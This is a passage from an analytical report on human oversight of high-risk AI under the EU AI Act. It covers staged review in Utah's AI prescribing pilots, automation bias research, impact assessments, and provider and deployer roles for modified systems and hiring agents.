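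Surveys suggest that few companies come close to this. In *The State of AI* (2025), a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share said employees checked a fifth of it or less. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

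Both surveys are more than a year old, rely on self-reports and cover everyday uses such as drafting text, where less checking may be reasonable. But many of the same organisations will have to appoint overseers by December 2027, and careful review seems unlikely to be a habit there already.

### Loosening review in stages

A deployer can begin with strict review and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with AI that issues prescriptions. The state has temporarily waived some of its rules for selected companies, and its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy supervises those companies.

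The first pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers renewals of existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The AI may not start new treatments or handle controlled drugs, and it must pass complex cases to a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases: a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy in the first, reviews each one soon after the AI issues it in the second, and checks only a random sample in the third. According to Zinsmaster's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (2026), physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI can act alone, and about 10% after that.

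The second pilot goes further, because the AI writes new prescriptions, though each still carries a clinician's name. Nolla Health began offering it on 5 October 2026 for eight topical acne treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 afterwards, once a week. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month.

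The number of cases in each stage limits what the state can learn. If reviewers find no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. After 100 faultless prescriptions, the AI could be wrong about 3% of the time, and after 250, about 1.2%. An error rate of 3% may be tolerable for an acne cream that may cause redness, but even 1.2% could be too much for a blood pressure drug if the errors are serious.

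Random checks also catch rare errors slowly. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are wrong, a 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance is 10%.

Utah measures safety partly by how often physicians agree with the AI. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports with separate agreement rates for the renewals the AI accepted and the ones it refused. A single combined rate could hide dangerous errors. If 95% of requests deserve a renewal, an AI that accepted everything would agree with a careful physician 95% of the time while missing every dangerous case. But even separate rates are weak evidence if the physician sees the AI's answer first and is inclined to go along with it. Having physicians decide some cases without seeing the AI's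 answer would give a better measure.

The pilots also raise the question of who decides when review may loosen. On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained to the state that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late, and urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents but said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. According to HealthDay, the office later dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list. Nolla met the board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board oversees its prescription reviews.

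Under the AI Act, no authority would have to approve such a step. Doctronic runs its own system, so it would be both provider and deployer and would set the stages itself. For the CV ranker, the vendor could write the stages into the instructions for use, or the employer could adopt them, as long as it did at least what the instructions require. The employer might have recruiters read every application for its first two vacancies, and after that only the flagged ones and a random sample. It should go back to the first stage whenever the vendor retrains the model, because the earlier results came from the previous version.

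### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also describe their oversight arrangements in a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses AI to rank CVs must do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer that uses the same system is exempt.

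The assessment has six parts. The deployer must describe:

- the processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how it will implement human oversight, following the instructions for use
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The oversight part of the assessment could reveal the staffing problem. If a hospital reports that it expects 1,000 applications a day and has one overseer, readers can work out that the overseer has 27 seconds for each. But Article 27 requires only a description. It sets no minimum number of staff, and the deployer sends the result to the market surveillance authority without having to wait for approval. The assessment's effect will depend on whether the authorities read it critically.

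The Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026, which its AI Office developed with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the template turns the parts of Article 27(1) into questions, and an explanatory notice covers matters such as who must carry out an assessment and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the duty to carry out an assessment applies from 2 December 2027.

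A public hospital will often also need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. The Omnibus lets deployers refer to that document or copy parts of it into the new assessment. But a hospital might copy a passage on data security into the section on oversight, where the authority needs to know who can overrule the ranking and how much time that person has.

### Telling workers and applicants

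Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Under the European Commission's text of the article, the employer must tell them "that they will be subject to the use" of the system. This clearly covers employees who apply for an internal promotion through the CV ranker. It is less clear whether it covers the recruiters, who operate the ranker but are not ranked by it.

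The recruiters have a reason to want to know, because the employer will record which scores each of them overrides and how long they take. These records are meant to check whether oversight works, but they also measure the recruiters' performance. National law may give recruiters more protection than the AI Act does. In Germany, for example, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A works council could agree to the logging on condition that managers do not use override counts in appraisals, which would also protect the recruiters' authority to disagree with the ranker.

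Article 26(11) covers outside applicants. It requires deployers to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. An applicant who knows that software ranked her CV can ask for someone to look at it again. Such requests would give recruiters a second source of cases to check, although the applicants who complain will not be a random sample of those the software ranked wrongly.

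## Over-reliance on AI output and who can reduce it

A recruiter with training, authority and enough time may still accept a bad ranking because software produced it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and they studied it in aviation long before AI reached hiring. It can lead a recruiter to reject a good applicant because the software scored her low, or to miss a forged diploma because the software did not flag it.

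Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. The term "automation bias" was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but they found nothing in the legislative history explaining why lawmakers chose this bias alone.

The provision makes the division of duties between provider and deployer harder to maintain, because the vendor has the duty but the automation bias arises among the employer's recruiters, whom the vendor may never meet.

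### How researchers measure it

A high rate of agreement with a machine does not prove bias, so researchers look for cases in which someone was right alone and went wrong after seeing the machine's answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates in front of them. Both times, they had a time limit for half of the images.

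The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but after faulty advice they replaced correct estimates with wrong ones at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%.

The AI's figure influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible, but giving bad advice as much weight as good advice is a mistake.

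### Causes and who controls them

Laux and Ruschemeier collect the causes of automation bias that psychologists have proposed, and conclude that the provider controls only some of them. Applied to the CV ranker, the causes divide roughly like this:

| Cause | Who controls it | How it might arise in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| The way the screen presents a result | Vendor | The recruiter sees the score before the CV |
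| Information about the system's limits | Vendor | The manual omits the poor results on scanned CVs |
| The effort it takes to disagree | Both | The software needs five clicks, and the employer wants a written reason |
| Workload and time | Employer | One person has 27 seconds per file |
| Incentives and accountability | Employer | Managers set a target for agreement with the ranking |
| Choice and training of overseers | Employer | A warehouse recruiter oversees the ranking of nurses |
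| Tiredness and personality | The recruiter, and partly the employer | Attention fades over the last 100 files of the day |

An experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows how much the interface can matter. In it, 290 people in the UK judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Three of the assisted groups saw the AI's yes-or-no recommendation, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. Another group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

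All the groups were about equally accurate. Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people needed before they said yes, which signal detection theory separates from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence, and those who also saw an explanation needed the least. The group without a recommendation needed about as much as people working alone. Participants who knew more about this kind of task were better at it, but the amount of evidence they needed fell just as much.

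The task was a word puzzle and the participants were not professionals, so the size of the effect may differ for recruiters. But a vendor that tests only accuracy would miss such a shift, because two versions of a ranker's screen could lead to the same number of errors while one produced many more wrong rejections.

The effort needed to correct an AI also affects over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked data labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work. People with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

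Employers are largely responsible for how much time people have to check AI output. In the pathology experiment, experts under a time limit relied on the AI more and made larger errors, though they did not abandon correct estimates more often. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The experiment was small, and Rosbach and colleagues note that other research on time pressure is mixed, with some studies finding that people rely on machines less when they are in a hurry.

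The employer also decides where AI is used in the hiring process. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025 for *Resume-ing Control*. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but generative AI had often shaped the information they based their decisions on, by helping to define the job, draw up interview criteria and summarise what candidates said. Many felt they had to use it because managers demanded it, they needed to work faster, or applicants were using it too. They reported only small gains in efficiency, and a loss of skills that was worst among junior recruiters.

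Interviews with twenty-two volunteers can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a warning beside the score may come too late. A vendor can warn recruiters about its own ranker, but only the employer knows that another AI tool wrote the job description the ranker compares every CV with.

### The case for a matching duty on deployers

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty in Article 14(4)(b). Their reasoning has five steps:

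1. The Act explicitly gives the duty to enable awareness of automation bias only to providers, because it follows the model of product safety law.
2. Where the bias occurs, it occurs among the people whom the deployer has assigned to oversight.
3. Deployers control several of its causes and remedies. They can lighten workloads, teach staff about bias, test people's susceptibility before assigning them, and put together more diverse teams.
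4. Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias, but it requires deployers to assign people with the "necessary" competence, training and support. Article 14 should determine what is necessary, and lawmakers thought this bias important enough to name it there.
5. Deployers must therefore enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes.

The inference from Article 14 to Article 26(2) is the weakest part of the argument. An employer facing a fine could reply that lawmakers mentioned automation bias in Article 14 but not in Article 26(2), and a court may hesitate to punish a company for breaching an implied duty. Laux and Ruschemeier call their reading possible and plausible, and do not say it is the only one. Still, it would require little of employers. It would be odd to call a recruiter adequately trained to oversee a ranking tool if nobody had told her that people tend to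 trust such tools too much.

The instructions for use are a more certain way to influence the employer. If the vendor's manual limits each recruiter to 150 files a day, Article 26(1) obliges the employer to organise its staff so that they respect the limit. The vendor can therefore use what it knows about over-reliance to impose a duty on its customers, but it has a commercial reason not to, since a rival system with no such limit in its manual will look cheaper to run.

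It is also unclear how much "awareness" requires. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will settle for a simple notice, such as a sentence in the manual or a pop-up that recruiters close out of habit. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider that never checks whether its measure works has not done enough.

Some measures reduce over-reliance without raising awareness of it. If an employer halves a recruiter's workload, she may rely on the ranker less without learning anything about bias. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for naming only awareness, and argue that providers and deployers would have to go further if awareness alone did not work.

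They also point out that Article 14 does not apply to a provider that uses the filter in Article 6(3) to take its tool out of the high-risk class. A provider may do so because the tool only supports a human decision, but the tool can determine that decision in practice if people over-rely on it. They suggest requiring providers to check their safeguards against automation bias before they exempt themselves.

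### Proving that it happened

A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a substantial fine, but an authority would struggle to prove automation bias from a single decision. Suppose a recruiter working alone wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants, but wrongly rejects 50% of those the ranker scores low. Of every 100 suitable applicants with low scores, she rejects 50, about 20 of whom she would have rejected anyway. The score caused the other 30 rejections, but nobody can tell from one file whether it caused that particular rejection.

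A series of cases can show the difference. The employer could give her 50 old files of suitable applicants without a score, and 50 similar files with a score that is wrongly low. If she rejected 10 from the first set and 25 from the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about twice in 1,000 trials. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes a similar test in medicine, a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. The study attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias.

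Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a company's oversight in this way after a failure would usually be too slow and expensive for a legal case. Psychologists have no standard test for automation bias either. The Implicit Association Test, the best-known test for a different kind of bias, measures how quickly people link social groups with certain qualities, and experts still dispute how well it predicts behaviour.

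That leaves expert witnesses, who would judge from documents and logs whether working conditions made over-reliance likely. In past cases where the science was uncertain, the Court of Justice has considered the experts' credentials and whether they worked for public or private institutions. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect research from public or independent institutions to carry more weight, so a vendor's in-house study might not help the vendor much.

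The employer's task is much easier if it collects the evidence before anything goes wrong. A few test files every month would show whether recruiters follow bad scores and would give the employer a defence.

### When people distrust the system

A vendor that tries hard to reduce over-reliance may cause under-reliance instead. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A screen that makes every score look doubtful could encourage it, and if the ranker is fairly accurate, the extra overrides can easily add more errors than they remove.

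The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found signs of aversion in its study of hiring and lending, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Germany and Italy to act as job or loan applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and decided how much of a borrowed amount to return. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" kind ignored both.

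Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had the fair system and some had the generic one. They earned money according to how well an applicant they chose had performed.

Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned more by following either system every time. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, although the researchers had told them relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

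Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but the discriminatory advice still changed the results. Professionals slightly favoured women when working alone, lost that preference with the fair system, and disadvantaged women with the generic system. The fair system did not remove their bias in favour of Germans. In summarising this result, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) first reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", then stressed a year later that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

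An American experiment found far more deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes each time to choose three of five candidates. Four of the five were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic.

Without AI, or with balanced advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When simulated AI advice strongly favoured one group, they favoured that group up to 90% of the time. When the bias was moderate, they reproduced it almost exactly. Hiring experience made no measurable difference. Even some participants who rated the advice as poor or unimportant shifted towards it.

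The studies' designs probably explain much of the difference in their results. The American participants chose among equally good candidates, so they had little reason to reject the advice. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and had stated their own preferences beforehand.

If that is right, a recruiter is most likely to defer to the CV ranker near the cut-off for an interview, where applicants look similar. Deferring there may barely lower the quality of the shortlist, but a small bias in the score can decide who gets the job. The employer should therefore examine those files most carefully.

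The European interviews also showed that oversight depends heavily on the employer. The professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, did not want to challenge its guidelines, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

### Warnings and training

The warning in the European experiment was about discrimination, not over-reliance, so the experiment is an imperfect test of Article 14(4)(b). But the warning was clearer than most notices in a manual, and the professionals still relied no less on the discriminatory system than on the fair one.

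Training alone does not seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to spot them.

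Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the loss fell only on the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points per case. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

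The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without solving the problem. The comparison group received good advice, so the 14 points combine the harm done by bad advice with the loss of useful help. A third group working without AI would have separated these two effects.

A more specific warning did better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. There were again six cases, this time with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, then a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations,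 with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. I would guess it was the traffic light, because it showed physicians which cases to check.

However, physicians who trust the colour are relying on a second layer of AI. If all three rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green when it should be red.

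In hiring, the vendor would have to build such a signal, and the employer would have to give recruiters time to act on the cases it marks red.

### Deciding first and slowing down

Another group of remedies, which researchers call cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept an answer. The software may hide its recommendation until the user has made a choice, or ask the user to say why the recommendation might be wrong. According to the research review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), these methods reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations when people make one decision at a time. However, in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three such methods failed to reduce over-reliance, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

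Users also tend to dislike cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that earlier research found the most effective versions were the ones people called frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Customers may therefore ask vendors for a way to switch off a forcing step.

Requiring recruiters to judge every application before they see its score would defeat the purpose of the ranker. Judging 20 random applications a day without the score would take only an hour, at three minutes each, and would show the employer how its recruiters decide on their own. The employer needs to know this to detect over-reliance.

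Slower interfaces work similarly. In the word-puzzle experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. The same difference for recruiters would add about 5.4 hours a day for 1,000 applications, but only about 40 minutes for 120 selected ones. The vendor can design the slower screen, but the employer has to pay for the recruiters' extra time. Benk and Miller found no gain in overall accuracy, so an employer that looks only at accuracy will see no reason to pay for it.

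Punzi and colleagues suggest milder options in their questions for providers of hiring systems. The software could reveal information step by step, or show several possible outputs instead of a single prediction. They also ask whether providers use recruiters' disagreements with the AI to update the system.

### A standard that refers to current research

Because the evidence is mixed and changes quickly, Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standard on human oversight refer to the state of research on automation bias. Laws on technology often contain similar clauses, which oblige companies to keep up with new knowledge without a change in the law. Ideally, the clause would cover human-AI interaction in general, so that providers would also have to consider algorithm aversion and other biases.

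Testing each oversight arrangement for bias would be the most thorough way to comply, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require such costly testing for every high-risk system. Instead, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. For the CV ranker, the checklist could already cover whether the score appears before the CV, how many steps an override takes, and whether the vendor has tested its screen with deliberately wrong scores. It could not yet include a remedy that works everywhere.

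They chose standards partly because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. The Digital Omnibus did amend it, but left Article 14(4)(b) unchanged. According to DIN, the draft standard has a section on "automation bias and human factors".

A standard can do less about the deployer's half of the problem. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards as tools for providers and manufacturers. A clause on the state of research would therefore affect the vendor's screen and manual directly, but would affect the employer's workloads and targets only through the instructions for use. The guidance that ISO/IEC is drafting would be a better place to address employers, although nobody has to follow it.

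## Modified systems and AI agents: who holds which role

An employer that alters the CV ranker, or builds its own, can become a provider under the AI Act. It then has to meet the design requirements of Article 14 as well as appoint and support the overseers. AI agents carry out a task in many steps and act through other software, for example by searching a register or sending an email. They make it more likely that an employer becomes a provider, because staff who cannot program can often set one up by describing the task in plain words.

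### Three ways for a deployer to become a provider

Article 25(1) applies to deployers, importers, distributors and other third parties. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, any of them can take on the provider's obligations in three ways:

- by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- by making a substantial modification to such a system, if the system remains high-risk
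- by modifying the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

An employer that puts its logo on the vendor's ranker and supplies it to its subsidiaries takes on the provider's duties, even if it has made no technical change and has never seen the code. For branding, though not for the other two routes, the Act allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently. The employer would be wise to sign one, because only the vendor has the test results. It is less clear whether such a contract binds the authorities or only settles which company does the work.

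A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The vendor's planned retraining every three months therefore doesn't count, and neither does an employer's choice among settings that the vendor has tested. But if an employer that has hired mostly men for ten years retrains the ranker on its own hiring records, the new version may favour men, and the selection rates in the vendor's manual no longer describe it. The employer would probably be the new version's provider. A law firm's blog post, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), notes that customers generally can't modify an off-the-shelf tool with a specific function in this way.

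The exemption for older systems ends when their design changes significantly, which recital 177 treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. An employer that retrains an exempt ranker in 2028 could therefore end the exemption and become the provider at the same time.

The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25. It also plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to the Cypriot organisation EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Neither set appears to have been published by early December 2026.

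### An employer that builds a CV-sifting agent

Suppose an employer wants an agent that opens each job application, checks licences against a public register, ranks the applicants and books interviews. The employer's IT department writes the software and pays another company for access to a general-purpose model of the kind that powers chatbots.

This employer is a provider regardless of Article 25 because it built the system for its own use. If it had instead set up a ready-made office assistant to rank applicants, it would probably have become a provider under Article 25 by changing the assistant's purpose.

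Before the agent handles its first vacancy, the employer must assess and reduce its risks, write the technical documentation, complete the conformity assessment, affix the CE marking and register the system in an EU database. Data Protection Report warns that these steps are harder once development is complete. If an IT department builds the agent in a week, the compliance work may take much longer than that.

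The employer also has both the provider's and the deployer's oversight duties. It would do well to assign them to different departments, with IT building the override and writing the instructions, and human resources testing whether recruiters understand those instructions. Otherwise the people who built the agent will also judge whether others can oversee it.

The employer could avoid most of this by giving the agent less to do. In the European Commission's draft, the filter in Article 6(3) can cover a tool that only organises CV information into a searchable database, or one that only schedules interviews. A tool that searches professional sites and draws up a shortlist is high-risk, even if a recruiter chose the search criteria. An employer that relies on the filter must still document its reasoning and register the system.

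### An employer that only edits a prompt

A prompt is the text instructions given to a language model. The legal result of editing a prompt depends on what the edit changes.

| The edit | The employer's likely role |
|---|---|
| In the vendor's ranker, a recruiter types "forklift licence required" into the vacancy field | Deployer, because the vendor planned for such entries |
| In the same ranker, human resources rewrites the scoring prompt to predict how long applicants will stay | Probably provider, because the vendor never tested this |
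| In a document summariser, human resources sets up a standing prompt to rank applicants | Probably provider, because the summariser now has a high-risk purpose |
| In the agent that IT built, someone asks for politer emails | Still both provider and deployer, with no new assessment needed |

The summariser example comes from *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, an article by the industry foundation AAIF. It advises teams to review the classification whenever they change an agent's purpose, tools, data access or the people it affects.

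The employer can measure how much an edit matters by running 500 old applications through the ranker with both prompts. If the vendor's error rate was 5% and the new prompt reverses 12% of the verdicts, at least 7% of the verdicts were right and are now wrong. The new error rate is therefore between 7% and 17%, so the accuracy figure in the manual no longer holds. That would be good evidence that the edit affects compliance. A small number of reversals is weaker evidence that the edit doesn't affect compliance, because all of them might concern women. If the employer has changed its idea of a good applicant, the old error rate is no longer useful.

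A recruiter who pastes six CVs into an office assistant one afternoon is harder to classify. Data Protection Report says a company can become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, and advises companies to adopt policies and, ideally, technical controls to avoid doing so by accident. But the Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its misuse, which suggests that a single use against company policy does not modify the purpose. The wording doesn't settle the matter. The provider defines the intended purpose and customers cannot rewrite it, so "modify" must refer to something the customer does in practice. A sensible test would be whether the employer has adopted the use, for instance by including the prompt in its hiring procedure or by tolerating it for months.

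### What the original provider still owes

When a deployer becomes the provider under Article 25, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must help its successor. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more specific in July 2026. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute page, the help includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
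- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Known limitations matter most for oversight. If the vendor knows that its ranker misreads scanned CVs, an employer that has retrained the ranker needs to warn its recruiters about this.

The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Under this exception and the Commission's draft guidelines, the result differs considerably depending on which product the employer starts from.

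| Starting product | Provider of the hiring tool | Help from the original maker |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's CV ranker, substantially modified | The employer | Required |
| A general assistant whose maker consistently rules out high-risk uses | The employer | Not required |
| A general assistant whose maker presents it as fit for almost anything | Its maker, because the Commission would class the assistant as high-risk from the start | The maker has the provider's full duties |
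| A meeting-notes tool whose maker never mentions high-risk uses | The employer, if it starts ranking interviewees with the tool | Required |

The maker of a general assistant therefore has a strong incentive to rule out high-risk uses in all its materials. This is fair to the maker, since the employer ignored a clear limit. But the employer must then show that the tool complies, and it has no right to the maker's documentation. It will often be unable to do so, which means that in practice a clear exclusion comes close to a ban on high-risk use.

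Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it to have a written agreement. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to this list, so the duty clearly covers the company that provides the agent's general-purpose model.

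Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers whose terms forbid high-risk uses. A model company could argue that a customer who breaks those terms is not entitled to an agreement, and the Commission's guidelines will need to address that argument. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models, even open-source ones. So the developer of a model that anyone can download would need an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, though it may not know who those companies are. Standard terms published with the model may be the only practical solution.

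Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, think the amended Article 25(2) solves only part of the problem. A model's provider cannot fully anticipate the risks that arise once someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular workplace. The employer therefore has to keep running its own tests after the handover.

### Who can build and who can exercise each ability

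The Act has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* page explains that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them, so an agent is high-risk only if it meets the same tests as any other AI system. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that other EU laws also apply, including the GDPR and the rules on cybersecurity and product liability.

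A hiring agent bought from a vendor typically involves four parties. One company provides the general-purpose model. A second, the agent builder, connects the model to tools and sells the result, which makes it the provider of the high-risk system. The employer is the deployer, and the hiring managers who give the agent tasks are the end users. The table shows what each party can contribute to the five abilities in Article 14(4).

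| Ability | Who can build it | Who can exercise it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the agent's limits and monitor it | The model company knows the model's weaknesses, and the builder can record each step and raise alerts | The employer's overseer, since a hiring manager sees only their own requests |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The builder through the screen, the employer through workload and training | The overseer and every hiring manager who relies on the results |
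| Interpret the output | The builder can show which files and registers the agent consulted, but usually depends on the model company to explain the model's behaviour | The overseer |
| Disregard, override or reverse a result | The builder can hold emails as drafts, but the email and calendar services determine what anyone can undo | The overseer before an action takes effect, and often nobody afterwards |
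| Stop the agent in a safe state | The builder can halt all steps together, and the employer can withdraw the agent's access to its accounts | The overseer, if the employer has given them the authority |

The builder can provide most of these abilities but depends on the model company for some. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's disclosure rules for general-purpose models are not detailed enough to support hands-on oversight of an agent. A voluntary EU code of practice for the most advanced models lists loss of control among the risks providers must assess, but it does not discuss emergency stops or oversight protocols for agents.

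Even if the builder changes nothing, the model company can replace the model with a new version, and the builder's tests then no longer cover the agent in use. The written agreement should therefore keep the model version fixed, or at least require notice of a change and time to repeat the tests.

The Act gives hiring managers no role of their own, but a hiring manager who tells the agent to "fill this post by Friday" may influence its behaviour more than the overseer does. The employer has to decide which instructions end users may give.

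An employer may be a deployer even if a recruitment agency runs the agent. Jones Walker reads the Commission's transparency guidelines to mean that a company that selects the tools, sets the parameters or directs the use of AI is probably a deployer. On that reading, an employer that dictates the agency's ranking rules would need overseers of its own.

### Linked agents count as one system

An employer might use several small agents instead of one large one. One agent reads the CVs, another checks licences, a third compares applicants with the job description, and a fourth books interviews. Three of the four might be exempt if each were considered separately.

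The European Commission's draft guidelines would classify several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a more complex one and their joint output materially influences an individual decision. The same would apply to agents that coordinate through linked actions and together serve a high-risk purpose. A component could keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into outputs that materially influence the decision.

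On this reading, the agent that reads CVs belongs to the high-risk system because its output is used in the comparison. If it drops the second page of a CV, the applicant's score falls. The interview scheduler could probably remain exempt if it starts only after a recruiter has approved the list and does not affect who is on it.

This approach suits oversight because errors can arise between components that each work as designed. For example, the CV reader might leave a field blank when it cannot read a date, and the comparing agent might treat the blank as zero years of experience. Testing either agent alone would miss the fault. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, similarly argue that oversight must shift to the orchestration layer, the software that divides a task among agents and passes their results along.

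The draft settles how to classify the combination but not who its provider is. If one vendor sells the four agents as a package, that vendor is the provider. If the employer buys them from four vendors and links them, it has probably developed a new system and put it into service, even though it wrote none of the agents. An employer that connects products through a simple menu may not realise it has done this.

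### Why agents strain oversight

Agents work fast, and each result depends on many steps. If a hiring agent takes 20 steps for each of 1,000 applications a day, an overseer who spent ten seconds on each step would need about 56 hours to review one day's work. If the agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time and the errors are independent, about 100 of the 20,000 steps would be wrong, and nearly 10% of the applications would contain at least one error. An overseer who checked 200 random steps would find one of those errors on average.

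Harm can also build up from steps that are each correct. The agent might send interview invitations at nine in the morning and give the slots to whoever replies first. Applicants who work day shifts would reply in the evening, after the slots were filled. A recruiter who read every email would find nothing wrong.

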